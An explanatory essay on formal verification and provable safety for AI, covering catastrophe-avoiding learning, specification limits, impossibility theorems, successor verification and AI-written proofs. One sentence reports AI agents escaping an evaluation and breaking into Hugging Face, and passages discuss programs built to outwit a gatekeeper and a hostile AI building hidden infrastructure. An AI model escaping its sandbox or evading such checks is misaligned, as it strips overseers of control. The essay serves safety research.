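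Christiano's red-team method requires a judge who can recognise a catastrophe when shown one. This is easier than describing every catastrophe in advance, but Cohen and Hutter warn that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. The method also requires that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever happens. No such policy exists if the judge counts an asteroid strike as the agent's failure, so the judge has to assess the agent's conduct as well as the outcome. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and would not work by itself.

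*Online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes* gives conditions under which such training could work and says they look hard to meet. Designers need an at least partly correct hypothesis about where catastrophes lie, and they need to know what mix of situations the agent will encounter. Training must also be separate from use, and an agent that escaped its simulation would end that separation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, so designers can't take the separation for granted.

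### How far the theorems are from practice

Computation is a major obstacle. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only when its set of models is very simple. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm replaces an infinite class of policies with a finite list, but the list can be enormous. For a class of dimension 10, a million steps and one number per situation, the upper bound on the list's size is more than 10⁵⁶ policies. The 2025 paper describes its algorithm as "not ready for practical usage".

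The 2025 algorithm must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. For example, when an agent types commands into a computer, two commands to delete a folder may differ by a single character, yet one removes a temporary copy and the other removes the only copy of a company's accounts. A distance based on the text would treat them as nearly identical, so the agent might run the second without asking.

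A guarantee relative to a mentor is also only as good as the mentor. If a mentor makes a fatal choice in one situation in a million, the mentor has about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe over a million independent steps, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do little worse. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is safe enough for some use, it may be better not to use the agent there. This is a serious restriction for the systems that worried Russell and colleagues in 2015, because a planner in a radically new context may face decisions that no human knows how to make safely.

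The evidence for these methods is almost entirely mathematical. Bengio and colleagues add an experiment to their theorems, but they leave open how to represent harm and how to cope with imperfect probability estimates.

Research on language model agents usually lets them try again after a mistake. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), for example, tests a method for helping agents learn from their own mistakes, using benchmarks that allow repeated attempts. The agents returned to 185 tasks they had previously failed and faced each one three more times, with up to two full attempts each time. The method raised the share of tasks they solved on all three occasions from 9.7% to 18.9%. But the agents had to fail first, and even with the method they failed at least once more on about 81% of the tasks.

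A company can have an agent ask for help without relying on any of the theorems. It can let the agent freely edit a backed-up copy of the company's files, but require a person's approval before the agent sends a payment or deletes a backup. This protects only against the irreversible actions that somebody has thought to list.

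## Whether requirements and environments can be formalised, and what automated proof changes

A list of forbidden actions is a specification, and it can be incomplete even if a program enforces it perfectly. A proof can't fix this, because it shows only that the program meets a requirement ψ under assumptions φ. People who accept the proof no longer have to trust the program, but they still have to trust φ and ψ. AI systems are getting much better at finding proofs, which saves a great deal of labour, but they have helped much less with deciding what to prove. How hard that is depends on the requirement.

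### Three requirements, from easy to hard

A program that sorts lists is about as easy to specify as any. ψ must require that every number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and that each number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy ψ. Together the two conditions are a complete specification, and anyone can check it by eye. For φ, we assume that the input is a finite list of whole numbers and that the computer runs the program correctly. Even with assumptions this simple, the proof may not match how the machine works. Many sorting programs find the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. If the proof treats positions as ordinary whole numbers but the machine stores them in 32 bits, a sum above 2,147,483,647 can come out negative, and the program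 fails on very long lists.

We could also formalise "the car never hits a pedestrian" by requiring the distance between the car and every pedestrian to stay above zero whenever the car is moving. But a car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, needs 19 metres to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. We could add to φ the false assumption that nobody steps out so close, or weaken ψ to excuse such collisions, which is not what people wanted. Slowing to 20 km/h beside parked vans would prevent this collision, but not one with someone who steps out 2 metres ahead.

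The car may also change the world that φ describes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. There is also no formula for which pixels in a camera image show a pedestrian. They address this by specifying the whole car instead of its image recogniser, since ψ can refer to pedestrians in the world model without defining what one looks like. Engineers still need evidence of how often the recogniser misses a pedestrian.

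It is hard even to write ψ for "the assistant never harms its user". Suppose we call advice harmful if it leaves the user worse off than they would have been without it. Then a sensible recommendation to take a job counts as harmful if the employer goes bankrupt a year later, and a verifier would have needed a world model that predicted the bankruptcy. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but point out that this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as telling someone a painful truth. And φ would have to cover the user, everyone the user deals with, and much of the economy.

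### How much of the world a proof needs

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson's main example of a threat too complex to model is a harmful DNA sequence. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Simulating a body would also require knowing its initial state. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain, finished in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take over a billion terabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

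Omohundro replied in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on that theory. Another reader objected that even an expert who knew the whole theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without having observed water. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, concede that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to discover by observation.

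A better reply is that a proof often doesn't need a precise simulation. An engineer can prove that a lift won't overload its cable without predicting who will get in, as long as the lift can't move when its load exceeds a set weight. The same is true of a DNA synthesiser that blocks known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow uses like these, for which their case is stronger than Dickson's. But a proof about known pathogens would not cover a new virus. Their paper also includes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

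Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a world model should include an estimate of its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes a bound on the probability of harm. Dickson answers that a 1% estimate of the chance that a machine makes a pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee that it won't. A bound of one in a billion would be well worth having. Including the uncertainty makes a guarantee less misleading, but someone still has to justify the number. In the power-grid example, the model would have to be wrong no more than about once in 1,700 years, and no company has records that could show this.

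They have two more general replies. One is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to model, so accurate models must be possible wherever the danger is greatest. But a planner's model only has to be accurate along its chosen path, and the planner can correct mistakes as it goes, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

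The other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, and regulators can challenge explicit assumptions more easily, but it doesn't show that writing them all down is feasible. A test drive on a real street assumes that the streets the car later drives on will be similar, but nobody has to describe the street to run the test.

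Learned world models could reduce the labour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as programs that people can read, and expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that even accurate prediction does not establish safety. A model trained to predict reward may treat two situations as the same even though an action that is safe in one is unsafe in the other. If a robot's model loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of view, it will predict a clear path and the planner may take it.

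Harm to the rest of the world is hard to specify even when everything involved is software. A reader of Dickson's essay asked how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet through a series of ordinary requests. A proof would need a description of every server the program might contact. Proving that a server resists a stated class of attacks is much easier than proving that a program will not harm any server.

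Omohundro replied in that discussion that he aims to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, so each server's designers would have to prove it secure. This is a more feasible task, but another reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge".

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics go further and say that general safety proofs are mathematically impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

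No checker can always tell whether a program will ever open a certain safe. For any program M, we could write a second program that simulates M and opens the safe if and only if M finishes. A checker that always worked could therefore tell us whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program.

Rice's theorem assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, and a checker that always answers and is never wrong. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. Designers can write programs in a form that makes proof possible and reject any they can't prove safe. As Omohundro told Dickson, "we don't need to verify general software". The theorem also doesn't apply to a single answer from a neural network of fixed size, because computing that answer always takes a fixed number of steps. The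 obstacle there is the amount of computation verification takes.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) extends this reasoning to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from each program's code whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and must base every decision on finite evidence that a machine can check. The table shows, for each rule, whether such evidence can exist for every program that breaks it, and for every program that obeys it.

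| Rule | For every program that breaks it | For every program that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

Running a program for long enough will reveal whether it opens the safe if it ever does, but no amount of running can show that it never will. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

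He also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook can't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A rulebook without mistakes can't approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

A time limit makes every question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the permitted number of steps. But a program can compute what the gatekeeper will decide about it and then do the opposite. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always answers correctly must therefore take roughly the whole time limit on some programs, so a faster one must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

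It is still possible to verify systems built to be verifiable, as Pérez-Acle says. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must run and no forbidden ones, and it can reject everything else. The Linux kernel already rejects certain add-on programs unless its verifier can prove them safe. The theorem means that such a gatekeeper will reject some safe programs, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

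Hard cases are also rare among ordinary programs. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. However, an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper would not write random programs.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that even individual decisions can be impossible to verify. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy".

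His theorem concerns any formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For large enough n, such a theory can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. Suppose it could for n = 1,000,000. We could write a program that searches the proofs until it finds one for a statement of this form, then prints that x. The program would need about 10,020 bits, perhaps 10,000 for the rules of the theory and 20 for n. But the theory has proved that printing x takes more than a million bits, which contradicts the assumption that it proves only true statements.

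Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given level of complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that the theory can't prove P(x) and K(x) > n together, because it can't prove K(x) > n with or without a policy, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. P(x) on its own may be easy to prove. If the policy is that a car's commanded speed must be below 50 km/h, a checker can read the speed and compare it with 50, however complex the rest of x is.

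Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output. But a fixed checker for these proofs is itself a fixed verifier in his sense, so if his conclusion were right, it would apply to his own remedy. Both his paper and Pérez-Acle's are preprints.

### A successor that is just as strong

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* raised a different worry, about systems that modify or replace themselves. Suppose system A acts only when a formal theory T proves that the action is safe. A designs a faster successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same theory. A can't check every decision B will make, so it needs a general argument: B does only what T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever B does is safe.

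A can establish the first premise by studying B's code, but it can't prove the second within T. If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that "1 = 2" is not one of them, and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Russell and colleagues say only that the "obvious way" of verifying such a successor fails, and there are other ways. A could use a stronger theory that proves T sound, but then every system has to give its successor a weaker theory than its own. If people already trust T on other grounds, they can trust B as much as they trusted A, without needing T to prove its own soundness. A could also prove a specific limit on B. For example, a verified monitor can keep B's drone inside a fence whatever B's reasons for acting, so the proof doesn't have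 to show that B's reasoning is sound.

Self-verification may also take too much computation. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified versions are NP-complete. As with neural networks, NP-completeness means that some cases are probably intractable, but not necessarily all.

### Why people can accept a proof from a system they don't trust

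A formal proof is a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check the proof by going down the list and confirming this for each statement. The result doesn't depend on why the author chose a step or whether the author is honest. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because there are many possible lists to search and only one to check. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists.

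A proof checker can be tiny compared with the AI that found the proof, as Metamath's is. Lean, a widely used language for writing machine-checked proofs, is also built around a small checker. Omohundro wants trusted systems to use code, hardware designs and even actions from untrusted AIs when such a checker has verified the accompanying proofs.

The same approach can work for controllers. Ammann, who runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, wants AI to search for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. One kind assigns a height to every state of the system. If every step lowers the height until the system reaches the lowest point, the system must end up there. Suppose a heating controller multiplies the error in a room's temperature by 0.8 every minute. If the height is the square of the error, it falls by 36% a minute, so the room approaches the right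 temperature. For a power grid with a neural controller, nobody could write the height function by hand, but an AI might learn one, and a checker could confirm that every step lowers the height.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024, Omohundro told Dickson that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Later results make that forecast look more plausible. In November 2025, *Nature* published work by Thomas Hubert and colleagues on formal proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for school pupils. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean.

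Readers don't have to check the steps of a Lean proof, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Suppose an AI formalising Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The resulting statement is true and very easy to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training AI to translate mathematics into formal language, counting a translation as correct if another AI can prove it and it is useful for proving other results. This test provides a helpful training signal, but a wrong translation can pass it.

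Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification has not kept pace. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. The rewritten code was not formally verified. If verifying it took as much work per line as verifying the seL4 kernel did, it would require about 770,000 lines of proof and nearly 18 person-years. These estimates are probably too high because kernels are unusually hard to verify. The main purpose of Ammann's programme is to reduce the work that verification takes.

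Even if proofs become almost effortless to produce, a proof about code that an AI wrote covers only the code, not the AI. If an AI supplies a sorting program with a valid proof of correctness, the program sorts correctly even if the AI meant to sabotage it. But the proof doesn't cover the AI's next answer, or the advice it gives in conversation. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

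Turning what a network has learned into ordinary code would allow formal proofs about that code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers the Python program, so people would have to run that program in place of the network to get the guarantee. The proof was possible because everyone agrees on what addition is.

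People still have to check the specifications. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and she wants tools that show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Researchers have found mistakes in one of Moon and Varshney's agent policies, in a requirement for ACAS Xu and in CompCert's description of the hardware.

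AI could also help with this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking it for cases that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects. For the sorting program, it might offer the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty list as the output, which satisfies the first version of ψ but not the second. A person can see at once that this output is wrong. For the assistant, the case might be a user who asks whether to leave a marriage, and reviewers could study it for a long time without agreeing on which answer would be harmful.
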